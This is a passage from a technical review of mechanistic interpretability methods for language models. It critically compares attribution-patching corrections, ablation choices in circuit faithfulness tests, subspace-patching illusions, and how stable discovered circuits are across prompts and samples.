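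In the sigmoid example at d = 8, the first term is −0.003 and the second is −0.011, so the reliability score is about 4, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The score correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, but the corrected estimate of −0.013 still misses 97% of the change. At d = 0, the curve has no curvature, so the score is 0 and fails to flag an estimate that is four times too large.

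For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and apply the correction at each. Five steps starting from d = 8 give 0.48, close to the true value of 0.50.

The next table shows some of the results. The error is the average gap between the estimated and measured effects for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The integrated gradients here move one head at a time.

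| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten samples | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
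| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run | 30.6% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was IOI in Pythia-410M, where it overshot and more than doubled the error. A correction can change a circuit, as with head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. The head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

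Some of the remaining errors are hard to explain by curvature. Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of samples grows, yet on IOI in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with ten samples and 18.5% with 35. Perhaps the estimates and the reference patches don't measure quite the same thing. The ten-sample result also weakens the claim that five-step HVP beats integrated gradients on this task with 3.5 times less compute. That claim is based on the 35-sample version, but the ten-sample version used less compute than the 35-sample version and had a lower error than both it and HVP.

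The reliability score is fairly imprecise. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two in three of the estimates it flagged were false alarms. It is also unclear why a researcher would correct a flagged head with HVP. One ordinary patched run gives the exact answer with a single forward pass, while a separate correction for that head needs at least another backward pass.

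The correction saves time only when one calculation serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by computing Hδ for all components at once and reading off each one's share. Taken literally, the share for component i is:

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The first term is the curvature along a single patch. The sum adds interactions with every other component, the same kind of mixing that Zhang and Wang object to in EAP-IG.

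### Are local repairs incomplete?

Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* and GIM are structurally incomplete because they address local curvature, while most of the error arises further downstream. For MLP neurons, they report that the metric's curvature across the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function. The two curvatures had a correlation of 0.04, and a correction based on local curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

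These two curvatures are not in the same units, however. If z is the neuron's input, f its activation function and M the metric, the chain rule gives:

M″(z) = M′(f) × f″(z) + M″(f) × f′(z)²

The first term is the local curvature, scaled by how strongly the metric depends on the neuron's output. The second is the curvature from downstream. The ratio of M″(z) to f″(z) leaves out the factor M′(f), which differs from neuron to neuron. Multiplying the metric by 10 would make this ratio ten times larger without changing the network, so a ratio of 66 doesn't show that the downstream term dominates. The 750% error is also not evidence against AtP* or GIM, since neither uses that correction.

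Zhang and Wang's own measurements provide a better test, and they suggest that most of the error for these neurons is local. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same effect on the model as patching it just after, but only the estimate made before the function has to approximate its curve. The median error was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it in Pythia-2.8B, and 35.2% and 4.3% in Pythia-410M. If most of the error came from downstream, the two estimates would have similar errors. Measuring after the function removes most of the error without extra computation.

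The argument is stronger for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, which is computed after the head's softmax, so any error in the gradient-based estimate must arise downstream. In Pythia-410M, the Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction lowered the median error for heads from 4.1% to 1.1%.

In a smaller comparison on the same model, HVP reduced the error for heads by 77%, GIM by 41% and AtP* by 34%. This is not a fair test of AtP* because its attention repair applies to queries and keys, not head outputs. Zhang and Wang also wrote their own version of AtP* and list it as needing the same compute as plain attribution patching, although GradDrop, as Kramár and colleagues define it, needs an extra backward pass for every layer. Local repairs leave some errors, and Kramár and colleagues say that AtP* can still miss components. But the evidence doesn't support treating local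 saturation as a minor cause.

### An accurate estimate of what?

Attribution patching, AtP* and HVP all estimate the effects of activation patching. The benchmark results suggest that estimating these effects is not always the best way to choose a circuit. The table gives CPR scores, where higher is better. The HVP scores come from Zhang and Wang, and the rest come from the GIM paper. The two papers report nearly identical scores for EAP and EAP-IG on these tasks.

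| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| HVP, five steps | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

Exact patching scores slightly higher than the other methods in GPT-2 small, but on the multiple-choice task it does no better than EAP, its crudest approximation. GIM scores almost three times as high on that task, even though it usually estimates single-patch effects less accurately than plain attribution patching does. Part of GIM's lead may come from separating helpful edges from harmful ones, which raises its CPR score. Another likely reason is that exact patching undervalues redundant edges.

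Even a perfect estimate of the noising effect will be close to zero for a head with a full backup, so a better gradient estimate can't reveal that head. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that such components are false negatives that their evaluation doesn't count. GradDrop may recover some of them, because one of its backward passes blocks the layer that compensates. Checking the top-ranked components with real patches won't help, because a real patch of such a component also shows almost no effect.

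## How much does a faithfulness score depend on what replaces the rest of the model?

A faithfulness test replaces everything outside the circuit, so the score depends on the replacement as well as the circuit. Suppose the logit difference is the product of a signal of 3 from inside the circuit and a gain of 2 from a component outside it, which makes the full model's logit difference 6. If the researcher replaces the gain with its average over similar prompts, which is also 2, the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. The same circuit recovers 50% with a gain of 1 taken from another prompt, and 0% with zero ablation.

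### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller and colleagues break a circuit test down into six choices. The table shows what researchers chose in the original tests of the IOI circuit and the docstring circuit. The docstring circuit completes the documentation of a Python function in a model with four attention-only layers.

| Choice | Main options | IOI test | Docstring test |
|---|---|---|---|
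| Level of detail | Heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads | Heads |
| What to replace | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, another prompt's value, noise | Mean | Another prompt's value |
| Token positions | All, or those in the circuit | Those in the circuit | All |
| Direction | Corrupt the clean run or restore the corrupted run | Corrupt | Restore |
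| Where to intervene | The circuit or everything else | Everything else | The circuit |

No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed made all six choices the same way, so faithfulness percentages from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the papers use the same formula.

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, whose published faithfulness is 87%, to see how much these choices matter. That figure comes from replacing whole heads outside the circuit, which leaves every connection among the 26 circuit heads in place, including some that Wang and colleagues didn't include in their description of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, they cut those extra connections too, and the scores rose substantially. With the circuit's own token positions, the median was well above 100%. This version best matches Wang and colleagues'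 description of the circuit as particular connections at particular positions. On balance, the extra connections must have been lowering the logit difference in the altered network.

Other changes also moved the score:

- Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages lowered it. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ignoring the circuit's token positions lowered it.
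- Sentences that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") scored higher than those that mention it second.
- The more prompts went into the average activations, the higher the score. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a higher score than dividing the two averages.

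The number of prompts probably matters because an average over only a few still carries traces of their particular names, which can push the model towards a wrong answer. Averaging over many prompts leaves little information about any one name. So "mean ablation" doesn't fully specify a test unless the researcher also says which prompts went into the mean, and how many.

The docstring circuit was just as sensitive. Its original score was the percentage of prompts on which the right answer had the highest logit. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges, the circuit did much better with average activations than with activations from other prompts. They note that its discoverers might have trusted the circuit considerably less if they had tested edges with activations from other prompts, and more if they had used averages. Taking token positions into account raised the IOI circuit's score but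 sharply lowered the docstring circuit's, which suggests that the docstring circuit's heads also do important work at positions its description leaves out.

### The replacement defines part of the task

The right choice among these replacements isn't obvious. For example, Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which sport a famous athlete plays, counting only the three possible sports as answers. When they mean-ablated everything in the model, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they resampled everything from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the replacements carried a definite wrong answer.

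The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, where it had to outweigh evidence for another sport. That is harder than supplying the right sport to a model with no information. The original study was looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute its claim.

The replacement can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this in a small model compiled with Tracr to output, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in this model carries only the position of each token. Resampling from another input leaves position unchanged, so a circuit can omit that connection, but zero ablation deletes the position, so the circuit must include the connection.

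Three search algorithms that used or approximated resampling appeared to make mistakes in an earlier benchmark, which treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer instead and had all three algorithms score edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in a second one that reverses a sequence.

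For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that predicts that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the researcher wants to take that for granted. This is sensible advice, but the effect of mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. An average over IOI sentences preserves the signal that a name comes next, while an average over ordinary web text would mostly lose it. Zero ablation also gives later components an input they may never have received in training, so a low score can mean either that the circuit is incomplete or that the zeros disrupted a complete one.

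### Can a score prefer the worse circuit?

If changing the replacement shifted every circuit's score equally, researchers could still use the scores to choose between circuits. Geng and colleagues tested whether the ranking of circuits is reliable. They call the change that replacement causes in a circuit's inputs "context distortion", and argue that a circuit may score well because it is robust to this distortion rather than because it reproduces the model's behaviour.

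They compared pairs of circuits of equal size using two measurements:

- Validation faithfulness, F, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the intact model's output and the circuit's output on 100 prompts. Higher is better. The replacement can be resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation.
- Held-out behaviour, Q, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts, always under resampling. For the greater-than task, Q is instead the share of answers that are valid later years.

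If B is the circuit with better held-out behaviour and W the one with worse, faithfulness misranks the pair when:

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Geng and colleagues first built candidate circuits without a search algorithm, so that a flawed search could not explain the results. They took published circuits for IOI, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms, and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit. They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to select the edges to keep. Every resulting circuit was the same size as the published one for that task.

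The table shows the percentage of candidate pairs that KL faithfulness misranked. The numbers in parentheses are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the worse circuit in those pairs. The discovery results pool all four tasks.

| Candidates | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IOI circuits | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Edited greater-than circuits | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
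| Edited docstring circuits | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Edited acronym circuits | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
| EAP outputs | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG outputs | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC outputs | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP outputs | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

For the edited greater-than circuits, zero ablation put more than half of the pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than chance. The circuits and their Q values are the same in every column, and only the replacement used for F changes.

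Changing the output metric doesn't reliably reduce misranking. Under zero ablation, switching from KL divergence to logit difference lowered the misranking rate from 53.4% to 24.6% for the edited greater-than circuits, but raised it from 19.5% to 78.7% for the edited IOI circuits. Under the other two replacements, logit difference did better than KL divergence for the edited IOI circuits. One difference between the metrics is that Geng and colleagues treat a larger logit difference as always better, so a circuit can score higher by overshooting the model, whereas KL divergence penalizes overshoot.

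The most extreme failures come from small models built to contain a known mechanism. In one such model, Geng and colleagues replaced three quarters of the mechanism's connections in 30 different ways. On average, the edited circuits gave the intact model's answer about 11% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the true mechanism. Yet under zero ablation, all 30 scored better on KL faithfulness than the true mechanism.

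This may be because KL divergence is very large when a circuit gives almost no probability to the intact model's answer. If the intact model puts all its probability on one answer, the divergence is 2.3 for a circuit that gives that answer a probability of 0.1, and 20.7 for one that gives it a probability of one in a billion. A badly damaged circuit that spreads its probability over many answers can therefore score better than a working mechanism that the zeros cause to put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.

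### How large are the losses?

Under resampling, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of discovered circuits were misranked, but these errors usually made little practical difference. On most of these tasks, Q averages 300 right-or-wrong outcomes, because Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 held-out prompts with replacements from three other prompts. The median loss among the misranked pairs was 0.67 points, or about two outcomes in 300. When two circuits are this close, even a perfect score would sometimes rank the wrong one higher, because the validation prompts differ from the held-out prompts.

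Larger losses were rare under resampling. KL faithfulness misranked 959 of the 5,316 pairs of discovered circuits on the four language-model tasks, but the worse circuit lost at least five points in only 36 of those. Under zero ablation, there were 506 losses of that size, or almost one pair in ten. Among the edited circuits, which vary more in quality, losses of at least five points occurred in 0.7% of all pairs under resampling and 21% under zero ablation. The case against ranking circuits by KL divergence is therefore much stronger under zero ablation than under resampling.

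But this comparison favours resampling, because Q uses resampling too. If Geng and colleagues had measured held-out behaviour under zero ablation, resampling would have been the method that didn't match. The increase from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that the two replacements rank greater-than circuits differently, but we would need a separate argument to conclude that resampling is right.

Geng and colleagues offer some evidence for their standard. The published IOI circuit has a Q of 99%, and average Q falls steadily to 48% as they replace more of its components. In the models with known mechanisms, the true circuits score at least 97%. The standard is less convincing for docstrings, where even the published circuit gives the model's answer only 34% of the time, and the "better" circuit of a pair is often one that fails slightly less. There is also no neutral standard, because a circuit with nothing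 replaced around it is the full model.

The first column of the table is also harder to interpret because F and Q both use resampling, so both come from circuits with the same kind of distorted inputs. They can disagree only because the prompts are different or because KL divergence and the model's top answer measure different things. Geng and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, noting that a small change in the output can flip an answer that was nearly tied, while a larger change elsewhere leaves the answer unchanged. Those misrankings therefore aren't direct evidence of context distortion.

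### Restoring the original signals

To test context distortion directly, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of discovered or published circuits. In each pair, KL faithfulness preferred the worse circuit on both the validation and the held-out prompts, and the loss in Q was at least half a point. The procedure had three steps:

1. Group the connections that either circuit excludes by the component that receives them.
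2. Choose some of the groups at random and replace their ablated signals with the signals from the intact model on the same prompt, wherever a circuit excludes them.
3. Check whether KL faithfulness now prefers the better circuit on the validation prompts, and if so, whether the same restoration also works on the held-out prompts.

They made ten attempts at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. At least one restoration corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had originally used resampling. Restorations at the 5% size corrected 60 cases, typically by restoring the inputs to a single component.

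The result shows that the ranking depends on the signals around the circuits, since neither circuit changed. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the wrong ranking. Each case had up to 50 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of reversing the order for no systematic reason, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time, though the real attempts weren't independent. Testing on new prompts rules out restorations that work only by luck on particular prompts, but the order of two similar circuits may still be easy to reverse.

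A useful control would run the same search on pairs that faithfulness ranks correctly. If restoration turned nearly all of those into misrankings, the 96% would be evidence that rankings are fragile, but not that intact signals tend to correct them. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. They caution that restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself, so they present restoration as a diagnostic and not as a better faithfulness score.

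### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

A patch can also produce the intended behaviour by putting the model into a state that neither prompt would produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this for patches that change an activation along only one direction and leave the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are how far the activations on prompts A and B extend along it, patching from A into B gives:

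patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) v

An activation with two coordinates might be (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. No later component reads the first coordinate. A later component would respond to a change in the second coordinate, but the second coordinate is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole activation from A into B therefore has no effect on the output.

If we now patch only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the difference p_A − p_B is √2, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The later component responds because the second coordinate is now 1. The patch has used the prompts' difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which affects the output. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the model uses this direction to tell A from B, although it normally uses neither coordinate for that purpose.

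The paper found this pattern in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small while looking for where the model encodes which of the two names in an IOI sentence comes first. It used distributed alignment search, an optimization method, to search for the direction with the largest effect. Patching along that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% after removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. Patching the entire MLP activation raised the logit difference by 8%.

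For comparison, the paper applied the same method to the residual stream after layer 8, which carries everything the later layers receive at that position. Patching along the direction found there reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, where a 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely. The reduction was 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the name movers' queries, and 123.6% when the whole residual stream was patched. The three interventions had similar effects, as one would expect if the model really uses this direction.

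The paper found similar misleading directions in GPT-2 XL when swapping facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along one direction in an MLP often changed the answer, while patching the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect. For any patch of this kind, the paper derives a small edit to the MLP's weights that produces the same output at the patched token. This may explain an earlier finding that editing a fact can succeed in layers that don't seem to store it.

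The argument that such directions are common is informal: they should exist whenever an unused MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream, which happens in many known circuits. Patching such a direction does change the output, so it can be used to control the model. It is an illusion only if taken to show where the model normally stores the information. The distinction between good and illusory directions is also a matter of degree, because even the good direction lost some of its effect when the paper removed the ignored part. Comparing the patch along one direction with a patch of the whole activation is an easy first check, and it would have revealed both of the failures above.

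### Ablated parts that cancel out

A circuit can also score well because the effects of the parts outside it cancel. In the earlier model, two helpful heads each add 4 logits and one suppressive head subtracts 4. A circuit with just one helpful head scores 100% because the test removes the other two heads together, and their effects sum to zero.

Removing only the second helpful head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, while removing only the suppressive head raises it from 4 to 8. If the parts outside a circuit were irrelevant, ablating any subset of them would barely change the output, but a test that always ablates all of them at once checks only one subset.

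In the IOI circuit, the effects of noising two heads partly cancel. Noising S-inhibition head 8.6 alone lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, and noising negative name mover 10.7 alone raises it by about as much. Noising both lowers it by about 0.6 rather than leaving it nearly unchanged, because the two heads interact. Omitting both heads from a circuit therefore hides about half of the damage from omitting 8.6.

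An automated search makes this more likely. If the search scores circuits on how closely they match the full model and how few components they use, leaving out two components with large effects that cancel scores the same as leaving out two that do nothing. Models with more components have more such combinations. Ablating random subsets of the excluded components is a stricter test than ablating them all, but it also penalizes a circuit for leaving out suppressive components that the researcher never meant to explain.

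### Optimal ablation

Since every replacement can disrupt the network in its own way, one option is to choose the replacement that disrupts it least. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component's activation with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = the constant a that minimizes the average loss between the ablated and the full model's predictions

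An ablation can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it into a state that never occurred in training. In the sports example, mean ablation mostly deletes the athlete's sport, while resampling also supplies a wrong one.

A constant carries no information about the particular prompt, so optimal ablation removes as much of that information as zero ablation does. It also never does more damage than any other replacement that is independent of the prompt, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than the loss for the best constant. Li and Janson therefore attribute any additional damage from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

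They measured this for individual heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. In the table, counterfactual ablation replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and resample ablation uses its value on any other IOI sentence. The last column shows the damage from optimal ablation as a percentage of the damage from that row's ablation, for the median component.

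| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from optimal ablation, relative to this method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the best constant. This suggests that a zero-ablation score mostly reflects what the zeros did to the rest of the model and reflects little of the information the component carried. Optimal ablation also comes closer than the other methods to ranking components as counterfactual ablation does. This is a practical advantage because counterfactual ablation requires carefully matched prompts, which are hard to write for many behaviours.

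When Li and Janson test a circuit, they use one constant for each component and send it along all of that component's excluded connections. The best constants depend on which connections the circuit excludes, so each candidate circuit needs its own optimization, which ACDC and EAP would have to repeat far too many times. Li and Janson use gradient descent to jointly learn the constants and which connections to keep, and report smaller circuits with lower loss than they obtained with other ablation methods.

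Optimal ablation makes the choice of replacement less arbitrary by measuring how well the model could perform without information from the ablated components, but the score still depends on the replacement. In the example at the start of this section, the best constant for the gain is 2, so the circuit scores 100% and the test doesn't reveal that the circuit needs the gain. A component with a backup can still look unimportant. Fitting many constants at once also makes it easier for the circuit to match the full model's output, and some of the constants could compensate for parts that the circuit should have included. At a minimum, researchers should fit the constants on one set of prompts and score the circuit on another.

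A lower loss for every circuit doesn't guarantee a better ranking of circuits. Geng and colleagues tested only resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation, so it is still unknown whether optimal ablation would rank the worse circuit higher less often.

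## Does the same circuit come back when prompts, samples and cutoffs change?

A faithfulness test evaluates a circuit that a search procedure has already found, using a particular set of prompts and a particular cutoff. If another hundred prompts of the same kind lead to a different circuit, a researcher needs to know whether the model works differently on the new prompts or the search is noisy.

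### A circuit is an estimate

Most discovery methods score each edge on each prompt, average the scores and keep the edges that pass a cutoff. If S_i(e) is the score of edge e on prompt i, then for n prompts:

average score of e = (S_1(e) + … + S_n(e)) / n

This average estimates the edge's mean score over all prompts of that kind. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average is σ/√n. Suppose two edges have true means of 0.10 and 0.09, and each has a standard deviation equal to its mean. With 100 prompts, the standard errors are 0.010 and 0.009, so the weaker edge gets the higher average about 23% of the time if the errors are independent. With 10,000 prompts, this almost never happens. Because the cutoff either includes an edge or excludes it, a small error in the average can change which edges are in the circuit.

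The usual way to compare two circuits is the Jaccard index:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

If two 100-edge circuits share 72 edges, their Jaccard index is 72/128 ≈ 0.56. Differences in size also lower the index. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 40-edge circuit, their index is only 10/40 = 0.25.

Two circuits that pass the same faithfulness cutoff can have low overlap when the faithfulness curve flattens early. Suppose 20 edges recover 90% of the behaviour, and each of 100 other edges adds almost nothing. Any circuit with the 20 important edges and 30 of the others passes a 90% cutoff, and there are about 3 × 10²⁵ such circuits. Two of them chosen at random share 29 edges on average, out of 71 that appear in at least one of them, for an overlap of about 0.41. The overlap is this low even though the same 20 edges account for most of the recovered behaviour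 in both circuits.

### How much do circuits vary?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They first computed exact edge effects on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

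They conclude that an edge's importance varies widely between prompts and that averages over a finite sample are unreliable. How unreliable they are depends on the sample size. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Variation between prompts mainly affects whether edges close to the cutoff are included, though there may be many of those.

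Next, they reran the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts, on new datasets of the same kind, and on paraphrased prompts. They measured quality by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

The original overall averages cover different tasks because the subject-verb agreement prompts were not paraphrased. The table gives averages recalculated over the five combinations of model and task that all three methods cover.

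| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Across all eight combinations, the mean overlap under the bootstrap was 0.561. That average includes an overlap of 1.00 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the search returned a circuit with only one edge.

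The bootstrap circuits varied most, which is strange because a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a fresh sample, so new datasets should produce at least as much variation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits also had a mean error of 0.66 under the bootstrap and only 0.15 with new datasets. Resampling alone can't easily explain that difference, so the original dataset probably differs from the new ones in some other way, such as its size.

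The search settings were also varied while the data stayed fixed. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven settings gave a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20. Overlap with the median circuit, a reference built from all seven circuits, ranged from 0.086 to 1. The overlap of 0.086 was between a 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit that shared three edges.

The IOI results for the same model suggest that the curve may be flat because the circuits are too small to work at all. If so, this is weaker evidence than it seems that different circuits can explain a behaviour equally well. Circuits with 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 edges all had an error of 0.69, meaning each disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of the prompts. Since adding edges made no difference, probably none of these circuits does much, and an empty circuit might score about the same. The tables don't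 include an empty circuit, so we can't check.

The results for GPT-2 small on IOI are more convincing. Circuit error under the bootstrap was only 0.11, but the mean overlap between circuits was 0.67. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 80% of their edges. This suggests that a search on this task finds a fairly stable set of edges, plus some that vary between resamples. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report the average overlap between bootstrap circuits and the variation in their error. That seems right regardless of how one interprets the Llama results.

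### Different edges, same computation?

Low overlap between circuits doesn't by itself mean that the model has several mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word and ten other words, then repeats the first five words, and the model has to predict the target. The task stays the same, but the words come from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of all four. Running the ACDC algorithm on three samples for each of the five conditions, in five Pythia models, produced 75 circuits.

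Each circuit outperformed all 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. A circuit no better than random would have about a 1% chance of doing so. But the test is easy to pass because the random edges didn't have to connect to each other. Circuits in the largest model kept about 2.8% of the edges, so a random circuit of that size has a probability of about 0.00002 of containing a given chain of three edges. Beating random circuits shows that the search found something relevant, but a circuit can do so while missing much of the mechanism.

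Circuits from the same band had a mean overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. For circuits from different bands, the means were 0.763 and 0.366. Changing the type of word therefore made only slightly more difference than drawing another sample of the same type. All four means are far above chance. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction p of the edges have an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.18 for the smallest model's circuits and 0.014 for the largest's.

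The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. On another sample from the same band, a circuit was 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate as on its own sample, averaged within each model. This held in the largest model even though only 21–27% of edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples. On prompts from a different band, average accuracy fell by 2 or 3 percentage points.

That drop is small on average but differs between directions. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The paper attributes this to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word ones. That is plausible, but it also means common-word circuits leave out edges that matter for rare words.

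Another of the paper's tests is harder to interpret. It adds the edges specific to one band to a core of edges found in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and 0.733 on the others, compared with 0.010 for random edges. The paper concludes that band-specific edges help across bands. In all five models, however, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the core and the complete circuit. We would expect this if the added set contained every edge outside the core, including edges shared by several bands, which would naturally help on other bands too. If the set contained only edges found in one band, they must be able to replace the shared edges almost completely, because the paper finds that edges found in at least three of the five conditions also close nearly all of the gap.

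Transfer shows that the circuits can do the same job, but not that they do it in the same way, because two branches of an OR gate would also transfer perfectly. The paper therefore swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as for swaps within a band. This shows that the model represents the result similarly for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence about the earlier steps, because a vector that already contains the answer would pass the test however the model computed it.

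The paper's positive control used small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorized rule after another. Direct ablations confirmed that copying and the memorized rule relied on different components in six of these models, and the same search and transfer tests detected the difference. The tests can therefore find separate mechanisms when the separation is large. For frequency bands, the safest conclusion is that different edge lists are poor evidence of different mechanisms.

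The same paper shows how a looser evaluation can hide the variation. Many studies, like the original IOI study, replace only whole components outside the circuit, which keeps connections between the components inside it even if the search rejected them. Evaluating the core this way raised its accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, so a core that does little by itself can look nearly complete.

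### When the prompts change form

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the form of the task, which is a larger change than replacing common words with rare ones. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example replacing the names in IOI sentences with letters, or asking about the eighth item in a list instead of the first. For each variant, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges and tested the resulting circuit on 200 other prompts.

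To test whether a circuit transfers from variant i to variant j, they compared it with the circuit found on j itself:

shortfall = faithfulness of j's circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

A transfer between two variants fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of their noise floors. Each variant's floor is calculated by repeatedly drawing two bootstrap samples of its test prompts, scoring the same circuit on both, and taking the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

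Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. This means 100 of the 272 attempted transfers failed, far more than noise in the test prompts should produce. Median edge overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for those that transferred in one and 0.54 for those that transferred in both, so overlap could not distinguish between the last two groups.

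The noise floor is estimated by resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, so it omits the variation in scores that would come from running the search on another sample. Some of the one-way failures could therefore be due to chance in the search. Searching twice on separate halves of the same variant's prompts would show how often a circuit fails to transfer when the task stays the same. The copying experiments suggest that such failures might be rare, but they used a different task and search algorithm.

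Rai and colleagues treat only the seven two-way failures as strong evidence of different mechanisms. This caution is sensible because a one-way failure can occur when one variant needs everything the other needs, plus something more.

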